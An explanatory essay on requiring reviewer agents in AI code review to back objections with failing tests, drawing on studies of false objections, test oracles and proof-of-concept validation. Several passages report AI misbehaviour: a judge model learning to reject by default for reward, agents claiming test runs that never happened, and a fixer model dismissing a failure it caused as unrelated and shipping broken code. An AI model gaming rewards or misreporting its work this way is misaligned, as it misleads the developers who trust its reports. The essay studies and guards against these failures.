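# Requiring a Failing Test Before a Reviewer Agent's Objection to Code Counts

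## The rule and the problem it answers

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the main codebase. Reviewers look for defects, and they also help keep the code maintainable and spread knowledge of it through the team. Developers have begun to give both the writing and the reviewing to agents, which are programs in which a large language model reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop. An *author agent* starts from the existing code (the *parent version*) and writes a change. A *reviewer agent* examines the change and raises *objections*, each a claim that the change has a defect. The author agent then revises the code in response, and the two agents may repeat this process several times.

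A test is a short program that runs the code and compares the outcome with an expectation written beforehand. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language-model tools, describes three steps: bring the system into a known state, exercise the change, and assert that it worked correctly. A *failing test* is one whose expectation the code does not meet. Programmers call whatever determines the correct outcome the *test oracle*. It may be a specification, a trusted reference program, or just the requirement that the program not crash. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that passing tests cover only the behaviour and conditions they exercise, so a reviewer can always suspect a bug that no test has reached.

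A *false objection* names a defect that does not exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often reject correct code, and *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found the same for hardware designs. One remedy is the *evidence rule*, which lets an objection block or change the code only if the reviewer supplies a test or an input that makes the code fail.

### Why unsupported objections cause trouble

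A reviewer agent can write an objection in a few sentences of plain prose, whether or not the bug exists. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge solutions to programming-contest problems, and in one diagnostic run they rewarded it only for the correct verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could usually earn the reward by rejecting. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to less than one, and its reward rose, but its accuracy on validation programs stalled between 56% and 58%. In their final design, a correct rejection by itself earns 0.05 points out of 1, and an input that breaks the program earns 0.75.

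Prose objections can also be convincing even when they are wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a critic model reviewing a contest solution that passed all 10 tests. The critic traced the program by hand through the first example, but left out a line that lowers a counter at the end of each loop, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of the correct answer, 3. The model defending the solution pointed out the missing line, and the critic repeated the same trace. Running the program would have shown that it printed 3, but a judge who only read the exchange had a detailed and incorrect trace to go on.

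Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, set more than 80 agents to look for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten of them examined a suspected "padding oracle", a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software reacts to malformed ones, and all ten confirmed it. A separate agent with a fresh context then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The reactions an attacker would need to tell apart were identical, so there was no flaw. Agarwal made an empirical check mandatory afterwards.

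A human author can dismiss a reviewer's false objection. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) records a review agent's claim that a change had removed required Java setup steps and would break the build; the developer answered that the steps had never existed. But a reader commenting at LWN (2026), a Linux news site, argued that developers do not react correctly to every review comment, so an overly convincing false positive can lead them to put a bug into the code. Another reader thought the worry overblown.

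Author agents can break working code in response to mistaken complaints. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had Gemini models write code for a simulated user who sometimes complained about correct work without naming a failing case. The models edited source files after 56% to 80% of those mistaken complaints, depending on the model. The code ended up broken after far fewer of them, 5% and 8% for the two models with published figures. When the complaint came after the agent had finished and tested its patch, which is closer to code review, the four models in that experiment broke a working requirement after 9% to 21% of the mistaken complaints. Bui also compared the models' confidence in each requirement before and after a complaint that named no failing case. Confidence dropped about as much where the code was right as where it was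 wrong, so the complaint did not help the agent locate a bug. These results cover one family of models and a simulated user, and a reviewer agent with more detailed arguments could do more damage or less.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) notes that even an edit that breaks nothing creates work, because somebody has to review it and, once it merges, maintain it.

### The evidence rule and its variants

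Under this rule, the reviewer agent must submit its objection with a test, or with an input and the expected output. The system that runs the agents then runs the test on the change. If the code passes, or the test breaks for an unrelated reason such as a missing library, the objection does not count. If the code fails the test, the objection counts and the author agent has to deal with it. The system then runs the test again on the revised code.

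The system runs the test itself because agents sometimes report runs that never took place. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a separate agent repeat every run in a fresh environment. *ExecCritic* (2026), which expresses criticism as tests, freezes each test before revision begins and lets the author change only the source code, so the author cannot remove the failure by editing the test.

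The rule moves the burden of proof to the reviewer. Without it, an author answering the claim "this breaks on some inputs" would have to show that the code breaks on none, which testing can rarely do. Under the rule, the reviewer has to produce one input that breaks the code. Deng and colleagues state explicitly that a valid counterexample establishes a failure, but the program may still be incorrect if none is found.

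Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, connect this approach with proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the recipient's computer can check, so the recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier. They distinguish three levels of support for an agent's work: the agent's own account ("testimony"), organised but unchecked evidence, and evidence that a check has backed ("grounded"). Giving reviewers organised but unchecked evidence led them to catch more defective patches but also to reject more correct ones.

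An alternative is to tell the author agent to use its own judgment. *GenoMAS* (2025), a multi-agent system for analysing gene data, does this with a prompt stating that the reviewer's feedback may contain errors and instructing the programming agent to keep its code where it disagrees. But the agent still has to decide after reading a persuasive objection. In a small sample from Bui's experiments, stronger instructions to stand firm led one model to leave its code unchanged after 54% to 70% of *valid* bug reports. In Bui's method, the agent records what it has checked before it reads the complaint, then answers a vague complaint by asking which case failed. This is close to an evidence rule that the agent applies itself. The method reduced unnecessary edits, but the agent still made them after 23% to 50% of mistaken complaints.

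The rule comes in three strengths. Under a *hard rule*, an objection without a failing test has no effect. Zhao and colleagues formalize this version. Their validator takes a program *S* and a bug report *r*, and returns either a *proof of concept* (a script, command sequence or input that triggers the reported bug in the running program) or the symbol ⊥, for nothing. They assume that a valid proof of concept implies a valid report, "but not vice versa". So ⊥ can mean either that the report is false or that it is true but no valid proof of concept can be generated, and a hard rule discards the report in both cases.

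Under a *graded rule*, an objection without a failing test can't block code, but it is kept as advice or passed to a person. Anyone adopting such a rule has to decide who reads the advice. Agarwal's pipeline flags a suspected flaw that has a strong argument but no confirming run, and sends it to a last round of criticism. Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues (2026) made the reviewer in *ExecuGraph* purely advisory after a confidently wrong reviewer suppressed correct code during early development. A separate evaluator runs the tests that determine whether code passes. The reviewer's advice seems to have little influence, though, because in their published algorithm the agent that rewrites the code receives the failed run's error output but not the review.

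The last variant *exempts named kinds of defect*, which the reviewer may raise without a test. Agarwal needed a similar exemption for suspected defects in the text of the C++ standard, where there is no program to run, and relied instead on disagreement between compilers or acceptance by the standards committee. If an exemption requires no substitute proof, a reviewer with no test can avoid the rule by describing its objection as one of the exempt kinds.

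### Three objections to one function

Suppose that a change adds a function to work out the number of the last page when a website shows a list of `total` items, `size` to a page:

```
def last_page(total, size):
    return total // size
```

In Python, `//` divides and throws away the remainder.

Reviewer A submits a test that `last_page(11, 5)` equals 3. Eleven items at five per page need three pages, but the code returns 2, so the bug is real. Once the author rounds up instead of down, the same test passes, which makes it a *fail-to-pass test*. O'Reilly's *AI code review only catches half of your bugs* describes a real example from Gson, Google's Java library for handling JSON data. Gson silently accepted duplicate keys when the first value was null. The review tool confirmed the bug with a failing test, patched the code, and verified that the test then passed. It based the expected behavior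 on issues filed by Gson's community.

Reviewer B submits a test asserting that `last_page(0, 5)` equals 1. The code returns 0, so the test fails. But under the specification an empty list has 0 pages, so the test's expectation is wrong.

Reviewer C writes that the function duplicates a helper elsewhere in the codebase. The objection is correct and the duplication is worth fixing, but no test that runs `last_page` can detect it.

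| Objection | Test result | Correct? | Hard rule | Graded rule | Duplication exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 11 items need 3 pages | fails | yes | counts | counts | counts |
| B: 0 items need 1 page | fails | no | counts | counts | counts |
| C: duplicates a helper | no test | yes | dropped | advice | counts |

The three variants differ only in how they treat C. None addresses B, because each checks whether a test failed, not whether the test was correct.

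The rule removes false objections for which the reviewer cannot produce a failing test. Suppose a fourth reviewer claimed that `last_page(10, 5)` returns 1. The function actually returns 2, so a test expecting 2 would pass and the objection would be dropped. The usual measure here is *precision*, the share of accepted objections that are right. With only A, B and C, the hard rule lowers precision from two in three to one in two. It raises precision only if there are at least two invented bugs like the fourth reviewer's. Whether the rule is useful therefore depends on how common such inventions are in real reviews, compared with objections like B's and C's.

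In this example, the rule loses C's real defect, so *recall*, the share of real defects that end up in an accepted objection, falls from two out of two to one out of two. Discarding invented objections does not raise recall, however many are discarded.

The rule also makes work for the reviewer. Reviewer A had to work out the right answer, write one line and have it run, but a fault that appears only when two processes collide, or only inside a browser, can take far more work to test. If the reviewer gives up on such a test, a real defect is lost, so the effort required also affects recall.

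### A correct fix that review made worse

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline built by Imbue, an AI company. One agent wrote a change, a second reviewed it, and a third, the "fixer", acted on the review, as a code author normally would. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and couldn't see the others' conversations. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that scores changes to real projects with tests hidden from the agents.

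One task concerned qutebrowser, a web browser that scaled percentages wrongly when it read colour values. Claude Opus, a strong model, wrote a correct fix that passed all the tests. The reviewer, an open-source tool named Vet, asked for regression tests (tests that guard against a bug's return) because the change had none. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them, but it also rewrote the rounding arithmetic, which nobody had asked for. The rewrite caused a test to fail. Sonnet saw the failure when it ran the test suite, logged it as unrelated to its changes and shipped the code.

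Vet was right that the tests were missing, so the case is not evidence that requiring a failing test filters out false objections. A hard rule would still have prevented the damage. Because the fix was correct, the tests Vet wanted should have passed on it, so Vet could not have supplied a failing one. Its objection would have been dropped and the correct fix kept, but the project would have gone without its regression tests. A rule that exempted objections about missing tests would not have prevented the damage.

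Such accidents were rare. Imbue found no statistically significant change in the mean score across its tasks, and the score stayed the same in more than 70% of trials. Review sometimes helped. On one task in Ansible, a tool for automating server administration, it raised the number of tests passed from 22 to all 23 under every configuration of the fixer. Imbue also ran Vet on 15 tasks where the first agent's code already passed every test. Vet raised issues on 8 of these tasks; six were requests for more tests, and two were real issues or potential edge cases. One of the 15 tasks got worse after the fixer acted. A strict rule would have blocked at least the six requests for more tests, most of which did no harm.

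The worst regression described in the post followed objections that were all legitimate, as far as Imbue could tell. A reviewer had flagged a memory leak, a typo and some dead code in another Ansible change. When Sonnet received a short summary, it changed 4 lines and the score stayed at 16 of 17. When it received the full comments with their long reasoning, it restructured 8 files and the score fell to 8. The memory leak objection would have passed a rule requiring evidence if it had come with a failing test, but Imbue did not check whether replacing the long explanation with a test would have kept the edit small. Imbue stopped Sonnet's catastrophic regressions by telling the fixer it could skip any issue it was not confident of fixing, and this change left Opus largely unaffected.

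In the qutebrowser case, a failing test was available, but Sonnet explained it away. An evidence rule governs what the reviewer may demand, but a team that lets agents revise code unattended also needs a check that rejects any edit that breaks a previously passing test.

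## What a failing test proves about an objection

A failing test proves that the code and the test's expectation disagree, but either may be wrong. Reviewer B's test wrongly expected one page for an empty list, yet it failed as reliably as reviewer A's, and running it a hundred times would not have exposed the mistake. To learn whether an objection is right, somebody has to know what the code should do.

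### The test oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns false for 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Running the function doesn't reveal that the answer is correct, so whoever writes the test has to know the calendar rule already. For most real programs, nobody has worked out the right answers beforehand, and doing so by hand takes a lot of work.

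Mughal and Bilal sort tests by what supports the expected answer. They list seven sources: a written description of the intended behaviour, the current code and its existing tests, an earlier version of the code, a separate reference program, criteria that a person supplies, a crash or malformed output, and the model's own knowledge. Of the 83 studies they reviewed, 35 relied mainly on a written description and 17 on the model's own knowledge. Forty-two reached their verdicts without any specification. An expected answer that rests only on the reviewer model's own knowledge adds little to the original objection, since the same belief produced both. Mughal and Bilal argue on conceptual grounds that some sources deserve more trust than others, but they did not measure this, and they concede that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested reference program.

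A test can easily show that a program is wrong if the program crashes on ordinary input or reads memory that doesn't belong to it. Almost any specification would rule out these faults, so the test's writer doesn't need to know what the program is for. Testers call this standard the *implicit oracle*. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the *general oracle*, the true expected behaviour of a particular system, which is often vague and sometimes not written down.

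Many bugs never cause a crash. Zhao and colleagues found one in Firefox's JavaScript engine that did not produce a wrong answer either. When a script negated the text "2147483648", the engine's optimised code always fell back to a slower path. In their test, running the operation 200,000 times took 165 milliseconds, compared with 5 milliseconds for "42". Whether that difference is a bug depends on how fast the operation should be.

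A mistake in the test can also cause a crash. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) imagine a code change that divides fuel consumed by distance travelled. A comment in the code states that the destination cannot be the current location. A generated test uses the same place for both, so the distance is zero and the program crashes with a division error. Because the test violated a stated assumption, Harman and colleagues suggest telling the engineer about the violation rather than reporting a bug.

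### Weak and strong catches

Harman and colleagues give these distinctions formal names. For a change *R* and a test *t*:

- *t* is a *weak catch* if it fails on *R*.
- *t* is a *strong catch* if it fails on *R* and the oracle's answer is that it should fail on *R*.

A strong catch is therefore a weak catch that has found a real bug. If the test also passes on the parent version, they call it a *regression catch*, because the change broke something that used to work. Becker and colleagues look only for regression catches, and they count a test as a weak catch only if it passes on the parent version and fails on the change. This narrower meaning is more useful in code review.

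The definitions do not specify how to determine the oracle's answer. Harman and colleagues assume agreement on it, and suggest that for practical purposes whoever wrote the change can decide. In a team of agents, the agent that wrote the code would then judge objections to it.

They also tabulate what can happen when someone runs a new test on both versions. These are the cases in which the test fails on the change:

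| Parent version | Change | Should it fail on the change? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | yes | catches a regression |
| passes | fails | no | wrongly blocks a good change, or even a bug fix |
| does not build | fails | yes | catches a bug in a new feature |
| does not build | fails | no | wrongly blocks a good change |
| fails | fails | yes | a real bug, lost if the team discards the test |
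| fails | fails | no | a false alarm, which the team should discard |

Running the tests reveals only the first two columns, which are identical within each pair of rows. Harman and colleagues recommend discarding all tests that fail on both versions, because a real bug is unlikely and a false alarm takes up an engineer's time. They call this their least certain recommendation.

Zhao and colleagues assume that a valid proof of concept confirms a bug, but that the lack of one does not rule it out. One run is enough to show that a program can misbehave, but a real bug may go unproven because it needs hardware the agent doesn't have, two events a microsecond apart, or more attempts than the budget allowed. The difficulty is deciding which proofs of concept are valid. Zhao and colleagues rejected those that imitated the program in a separate script without running the real code, those that stopped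 with an unrelated error, and those that relied on an unrealistic setup when ordinary use could have triggered the bug. Someone still has to decide that the behaviour is wrong, so the oracle problem becomes part of the validity check.

### An acceptance check, step by step

A team can combine the safeguards in these systems into one six-step check. An ordinary program can carry out most of the first four steps. The last two need judgment from a person or another model.

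The reviewer agent may change only test files. Otherwise it could make the code fail by altering the code or its settings, perhaps by accident while investigating, and its objection would be true only of the altered version. A test file could still contain its own faulty copy of the function, so the system should also record which lines run and confirm that the test reaches the code under review.

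Having the system run the test several times in a clean environment guards against test runs the reviewer invented, failures caused by files left over from earlier work, and many *flaky* tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Google reported on its testing blog in 2016 that almost 16% of its tests had some flakiness, and that flaky tests were involved in about 84% of the changes from passing to failing it observed after code submission. If a test fails at random one time in ten, requiring five failures in a row lets it through about once in 100,000 attempts. But the same requirement would nearly always reject a correct test for a timing bug that appears in a third of runs. Repetition also doesn't help if the cause of a false failure persists. Becker and colleagues list a web server that was down and a broken test runner among the sources of false alarms at Meta.

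**3. The test fails on the change.** This requirement removes objections that misread the code, such as the critic's claim that a contest program printed −1 instead of 3. It works only when the reviewer is wrong about what the code does but right about what it should do.

**4. The test passes on the parent version.** This requirement removes tests that no version could pass, such as those with a badly built *mock* (a stand-in for a component that the test doesn't run for real). It also removes complaints about behaviour that the change did not introduce. If `last_page` had replaced an older function that also returned 0 for an empty list, reviewer B's test would have failed on both versions and the objection would have been dropped. Becker and colleagues had 13,001 tests that failed on a change, left over from a system built for another purpose. Only 29 of them (0.2%) passed on the parent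 version.

A test can satisfy this step and still be wrong, for example when the change altered the behaviour on purpose. Harman and colleagues imagine a change titled "add location details to lookup query" and a test that expects the location field to be empty. The test passes on the parent version and fails on the change because the change adds location details, as intended.

The parent version may also contain a bug that the change repairs. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often a model writes tests that pass with such a bug and fail once it is fixed. They took 145 changes from three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), planted small faults in the code, and kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests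 from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault, and 16% to 37% failed on both. In one SciPy case, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should.

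If the faulty code were the parent version and the correct code were the change, each of those tests would be a weak catch that blocks a fix. The percentages don't apply to reviewer agents, because Charoosaei and colleagues told the model to keep revising each test until it passed on the faulty code, which favours tests that match the faulty behaviour. A reviewer agent can see both versions and is looking for failures. But for reviewer agents too, a pass on the parent version shows only that the old code met the expectation written into the test.

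For a new feature, the parent step is impossible because the test calls something that doesn't exist yet. Several of Mughal and Bilal's sources can take its place: a written requirement, an independent program that does the same job, or a crash on legitimate input. A team could also have a model write several versions of the feature and see whether they agree, but Mughal and Bilal regard this as weaker than an independent program because the same model may make the same mistake each time. If the test passes once the author has revised the code, that shows the expectation can be met, which rules out some broken tests. It doesn't show that the expectation is correct, since reviewer B's test would also pass if the author changed `last_page(0, 5)` to return 1.

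**5. The failure matches the objection.** A reviewer may claim that a function loses data but submit a test that fails because of a misspelled variable. Becker and colleagues found undefined variables, broken mocks, and tests that required a method to be called a particular number of times among their false alarms. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of how models misunderstand the bugs they repair, lists generated tests that check for the wrong exception, never reach the faulty code, or leave out the boundary value that triggers the bug. Even when the objection is right, a mismatched test may lead the author agent to change the code to satisfy the test and leave the real bug in place.

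Zhao and colleagues' checking agent names the signal it expects before it repeats the run. In one case, the report claimed that a program cut a 64-bit number down to 32 bits and could overflow. The agent decided that a real overflow should trigger a warning from Undefined Behavior Sanitizer, a tool that reports operations whose result the programming language leaves undefined. It ran the proof of concept in several settings, saw no such warning, and rejected the claim. The same agent also judges whether a real user or attacker could cause the failure in normal operation.

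**6. Someone traces the expectation to a specification.** The reviewer has to cite the requirement, documentation or bug report that the expected answer comes from. This step stops reviewer B, because under the specification an empty list has 0 pages. It also stops the test for an empty location field, because even a short title is enough to show what the author intended. Harman and colleagues call the search for such hints in titles, comments and old discussions "oracle scavenging".

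Whether an objection is correct can also depend on the version of the specification. A report about Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, claimed that copying zero bytes from a null pointer was undefined behaviour in Rust. Zhao and colleagues' analysing agent found the copy at the reported location, then compared two versions of the Rust documentation and saw that the rule had changed. It rejected the report before anyone wrote a test.

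Some false objections pass all six steps. A reviewer can cite a real sentence and misread it, or insist on one of two behaviours the specification allows. The specification may also be wrong, or may not yet reflect a decision the team has made. Developers told Zhao and colleagues that two of the bugs the researchers had reported were intended behaviour, and revised the documentation to make this clear. Harman and colleagues add that engineers can disagree about what a system should do, and that one engineer's view can change over time. In those cases no check could settle the objection, because there is no agreed answer.

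If a project has no written specification, the last step would reject every objection except those about crashes. The team could then ask a person, or use the parent version's behaviour as the standard and tolerate some objections to deliberate changes.

### How much the check filters

The effect on precision depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of a reviewer's objections that are right, *s* the chance that a right objection gets an accepted test, and *f* the chance that a wrong one does. Out of *N* objections, *pN* are right and *psN* of those survive. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are wrong, and (1 − *p*)*fN* of those survive. Precision after the check is the number of right survivors divided by the number of all survivors, and *N* cancels:

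precision afterwards = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The formula is easier to use with odds. Before the check, the odds that an objection is right are *p* to (1 − *p*). The check multiplies those odds by *s*/*f*, so if *s* equals *f*, precision stays the same no matter how many objections the check rejects.

For example, if *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, the check multiplies the odds by six. The table uses these values for 100 objections from a poor reviewer and 100 from a good one, with results rounded to whole objections.

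| | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Right objections accepted | 18 | 50 |
| Right objections lost | 12 | 34 |
| Wrong objections accepted | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong objections removed | 63 | 14 |
| Precision before | 30% | 84% |
| Precision afterwards | 72% | 97% |
| Share of rejected objections that were right | 16% | 70% |

For the poor reviewer, the check removes 63 wrong objections and 12 right ones, which turns a mostly wrong list into a mostly right one. For the good reviewer, it removes about 14 wrong objections and about 34 right ones. Whether the check is worthwhile in either case depends on how much harm a missed bug does compared with a false alarm.

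The last row shows that when the poor reviewer's objection fails the check, it is probably false, so ignoring it is reasonable. But most of the good reviewer's objections that fail the check are right. A hard rule ignores rejected objections from both reviewers, while a graded rule keeps them as advice. The graded rule is therefore more useful when the reviewer is good.

The check affects recall only through *s*. If each right objection concerns a different defect, a reviewer whose objections cover 50% of the real defects will cover 30% of the real defects after a check with *s* = 0.6. A stricter check usually lowers *f*, but it can also lower *s*, as the timing bug example shows.

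The value of *f* depends on what kinds of mistakes the reviewer makes. An objection that misreads the code has almost no chance of passing, because the code won't fail a test with the right expected answer. One that mistakes the intended behaviour can pass easily if nobody looks for a specification. So a check without the last step might have an *f* near 0.1 if a tenth of the reviewer's wrong objections are mistakes about intent, and near 0.5 if half are. *f* also depends on how strictly someone examines the evidence. Zhao and colleagues' results correspond to an *f* of 0.04 or 0.15 for their full system, and 0.85 or more for ordinary coding agents that judged their own proofs of concept.

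The formula also treats *s* and *f* as fixed, but retries can raise both. Suppose the system lets the reviewer submit five tests per objection and accepts the objection if any of them passes the check. If the attempts were independent, *s* would rise from 0.6 to 0.99 and *f* from 0.1 to 0.41, and the poor reviewer's precision would fall from 72% to 51%. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer with a wrong idea tends to repeat it, so the true effect could be smaller. Still, a team that allows retries in order to lose fewer real bugs should expect more false objections to pass.

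### Whether a wrong test does more harm than a wrong comment

A wrong test may persuade an author agent more than the same claim in a comment, which the agent may be able to dismiss. A failing test looks like a fact, and agents that write code routinely work until the tests pass. If wrong tests are more persuasive, the evidence rule would leave fewer false objections but make each one more dangerous.

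A wrong test can also outlast the review. Once the author has changed correct code to satisfy it, the test passes, and the team may add it to the project's permanent tests. Anyone who later restores the correct behaviour will then see a failure, whereas a mistaken comment left in an old discussion does not block later changes. Charoosaei and colleagues followed their fault-protecting tests through later changes to the same projects, and 83% to 91% were still protecting the fault at the end of the period studied. The projects' own tests later exposed the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

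But a test makes the reviewer's expectation explicit. Reviewer B's test contains a single claim, that `last_page(0, 5)` should equal 1, and a reader can compare it with the specification in seconds. A paragraph about edge cases and user experience could have taken some effort to refute.

Becker and colleagues' experience supports this, at least for human readers. When a test suggested that a change had broken something, they described the changed behaviour to the engineer in plain words, without showing the test. For instance, they would say that an expression used to evaluate to true and now evaluates to false, and ask whether that was expected. Most of the 41 engineers they contacted were looking at a false alarm, and the engineers reported that dismissing one took only a few minutes. But the time needed depends on the claim, and Becker and colleagues estimate that confirming a change in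 the order of some elements in a large data structure would typically take orders of magnitude longer.

Those engineers had written the changes and knew what they intended. An author agent may know only what is in its instructions, and if these don't cover empty lists, it has no better grounds than the reviewer for preferring 0 to 1. Neither Becker's group nor Charoosaei's compared wrong tests with wrong comments directly, so we don't know how large the danger is. The reply is convincing when the expectation is short and someone who knows the intended behaviour reads it. A team can meet both conditions by requiring the reviewer to state the expected behaviour in one sentence next to the test, and by keeping any new test out of the permanent suite until someone other than the two agents has approved that sentence.

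## Experiments on filtering out false bug claims

How many false bug claims an evidence rule can filter out depends on how often reviewers are wrong. Most measurements of this error rate come from reviewers that read code without running anything.

### How often unsupported reviews are wrong

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen gave five models more than 700 small Python tasks from three public collections. HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming exercises, and QuixBugs contains algorithms with known defects. For each task, the models saw a written requirement and either a correct or a buggy solution. They had to say whether the code met the requirement, without tests and without running the code.

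Jin and Chen used three prompts. The model answered only yes or no with the first, and added a short reason with the second. With the third, it also had to correct any code it rejected, which is the closest of the three to what a reviewer does. The table gives the percentage of *correct* solutions that each model rejected.

| Model | HumanEval: verdict | + reason | + reason and fix | MBPP: verdict | + reason | + reason and fix |
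|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

Every model rejected more correct code under the fullest prompt than when asked only for a verdict. On MBPP, the fullest prompt reduced the number of buggy programs GPT-4o accepted from 19 to almost none, but increased the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

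Half the solutions in this experiment were buggy, which makes the reviewers look more reliable than they would on code with fewer bugs. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the bare verdict rejected about 98% of the buggy solutions and 26% of the correct ones, so roughly four in five of its rejections were right. If only one solution in ten had been buggy, fewer than three in ten rejections would have been right at the same error rates.

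The percentages are a poor guide to how a current reviewer would perform. All five models are old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The exercises are also tiny compared with a change to a real project. Jin and Chen concede that some requirements allow more than one reading, so a few of the "false" rejections may have been reasonable.

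Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the model's main complaint. In 48% the model claimed that the algorithm was wrong, often without an example anyone could check, and in 13% it claimed a boundary error, such as `<` where the code needed `<=`. Requiring a failing test should remove most of these. But in another 14% the model relied on a requirement that the task never stated, and in 12% it misread a stated requirement. If real reviewers erred in the same proportions, a rule that didn't check the test against a specification might let through about a quarter of false objections.

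When the models rightly rejected buggy code under the fullest prompt, their explanations described the visible symptom correctly at least 91% of the time for every model and collection, but named the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. This weakness matters less when a reviewer must supply a failing test, because the test records the symptom and the code's author can diagnose the cause.

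Jin and Chen then tried a filter that runs code. Whenever a model rejected a solution and offered a fix, they ran both versions on the collection's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, the filter overturned the rejection. If the original failed and the fix passed, the rejection stood. If both failed, they showed the model the failed tests and had it judge again, up to twice.

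Averaged over the five models, the share of correct code rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Acceptance of buggy code never rose by more than 2.5 percentage points. This is a large effect, but the collections' tests are close to an answer key, which reviewers of new code don't have. Correct solutions should pass those tests, so many of the remaining rejections presumably were based on a GPT-4o test with a wrong expected result or came from a model that offered no usable fix.

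Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, tested reviewers on changes to real projects. They started from SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues with the code that fixed them, and traced the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them. The reviewer saw that change without being told where the bug was. One reviewer design read the change once. The other, which follows the Reflexion method, was then told to check its own review for missed bugs. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified every comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise, meaning wrong, irrelevant or insignificant.

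The table covers the 174 changes that Pereira and colleagues checked by hand. The comment counts are approximate and follow from their published percentages.

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments | Noise | Noise as a share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 47 | 1,320 | 220 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 57 | 1,120 | 380 | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 32 | 910 | 230 | 26% |
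| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 48 | 1,500 | 790 | 52% |

With GPT-5.2, the second look found 10 more bugs but also produced about 160 more noise comments. With GPT-5-mini, it found 16 more bugs and produced about 550 more noise comments. Pressing a reviewer to find everything raises recall, but many of the extra comments are wrong or useless.

Pereira and colleagues report a precision of only 3% to 5%, but this greatly understates the reviewers' accuracy because a correct comment about any bug other than the one known bug counts as wrong. The noise share is closer to a rate of false objections, although it includes trivial comments, and the judge that sorted the comments ran no code. For the best reviewer, 84% of comments were useful, which matches a hand-checked sample from c-CRAB, another review benchmark, where 77 of 92 were. Both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini date from 2025 and have successors.

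Between a sixth and a half of a reviewer's comments on real code changes were noise, depending on the model and how hard the instructions pushed it. An evidence rule might let a team push the reviewer hard and filter out the noise afterwards.

### Demanding a proof for every report

Zhao and colleagues built ANYPoC to work this way. A simple reporter agent studies a project's past bug fixes, looks for similar code elsewhere in the project and reports anything suspicious. It produced roughly 2,700 reports on 12 large systems, including Firefox, Chromium and SQLite, and most were noise. ANYPoC then divides the work of filtering the reports among several agents.

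The *analyser* checks the facts in the report. It reads the code, traces the claimed cause to the claimed consequence, looks up documentation, and decides what observation would demonstrate the bug. If the report is wrong, the analyser stops. Otherwise, it gives the next agent a summary so that agent doesn't need to search through the code at length.

The *generator* writes a proof of concept, revises it until it triggers the bug, then cuts it down to a minimal version. Zhao and colleagues noticed that generators sometimes finished without having run their final proof of concept correctly, so they send a second prompt telling the agent to run it again and save the logs. If the generator gives up, the system discards the report.

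The *checker* agent repeats the run in a fresh environment. It receives the report, the proof and the logs, but none of the generator's reasoning, and it gives its own results priority over the logs.

ANYPoC also has a *knowledge base*, a folder of notes that starts empty for each project. After every attempt, another agent reviews what the generator did and records anything reusable, such as how to build a debug version of Firefox. Later generators read the notes and rate them from −10 to 10. The models tended to write notes too specific to one bug, so a separate agent screens each note before it is added.

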